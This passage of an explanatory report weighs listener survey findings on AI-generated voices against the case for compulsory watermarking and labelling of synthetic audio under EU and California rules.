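| More favourable | 48% | 25% |
| Less favourable | 4% | 20% |
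| No change (calculated) | 48% | 55% |

After learning that the voice was AI, slightly more people warmed to it than turned against it. Learning that the voice was human had a much better effect. Stations therefore have a reason to advertise that their presenters are human, as iHeartMedia does with its "Guaranteed Human" campaign. They have little to gain from disclosing that a voice is synthetic, and doing so risks annoying a fifth of their listeners.

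People react more negatively to losing a presenter they know. In an Edison Research survey, reported in Talkers' *Edison* (2026), 66% of weekly podcast listeners reacted negatively to the idea of an AI version of their favourite host, and one third said they would feel "deceived". The question was hypothetical, and listeners care more about their relationship with a host than about an anonymous advertisement, so the result is compatible with the milder reactions in the radio study.

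*New research reveals Australians' concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (Nickels, 2026) describes a pilot survey of 61 people by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. Many felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised that a voice was artificial. Respondents were more concerned about artificial voices in factual content than in fiction or lifestyle programmes. The researchers acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent the Australian population, so it can't show how common these reactions are.

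All three studies measured what people felt, and none shows that a label helps them resist a false message. The verified-source labels in Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment had no statistically significant effect on detection. A political video can also still do harm when viewers know it is fake.

### Should marking be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory marking is that listeners would no longer have to recognise synthetic speech by ear, which they often can't do. A generator can add a watermark automatically for very little money. Checking for a watermark also causes fewer false accusations than guessing from the sound. AudioSeal raised no false alarms in the 2026 comparison, whereas some commercial detectors flag several genuine clips in every hundred.

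A legal duty to disclose also removes a disadvantage for honest companies, provided that it applies to their competitors and authorities enforce it. Without it, a station that discloses its use of synthetic audio could lose some goodwill, which would give an advantage to competitors that don't disclose theirs.

Open models are harder to regulate. The EU Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to Article 50, so the developer of an open generator still has to mark its output. Microsoft, for example, built an inaudible watermark and a spoken disclaimer into VibeVoice. But developers can't ensure that copies running on other people's computers keep marking their output. From January 2027, California will prohibit websites that host generators for download from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required marks. That will make unmarked generators harder to find, but it won't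 affect copies that people already have.

A fine for failing to label synthetic audio won't deter someone already prepared to commit fraud. Marking can still catch careless offenders who use an ordinary commercial service, and it may help investigators trace the account used to make a clip. It offers much less protection on a telephone call, where a watermark helps only if it survives transmission and somebody is checking for it.

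The most serious objection is that labels could make unlabelled fakes more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that participants judged false headlines without warnings to be more accurate when other headlines had warnings than when none did. Labels on synthetic audio could have a similar effect once they become common, but voices differ enough from headlines that researchers would need to test this. A forger might also discredit a genuine recording by adding a watermark that identifies it as synthetic.

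These objections are stronger against treating unmarked audio as genuine than against marking itself. A platform can report "AI watermark found" or, if it finds none, "origin unknown", without vouching for a clip that nobody has verified. If platforms report results this way, compulsory marking is worthwhile for the many podcasts, advertisements and customer service calls whose makers have no reason to hide their use of AI, even though it will do little to stop a determined fraudster.
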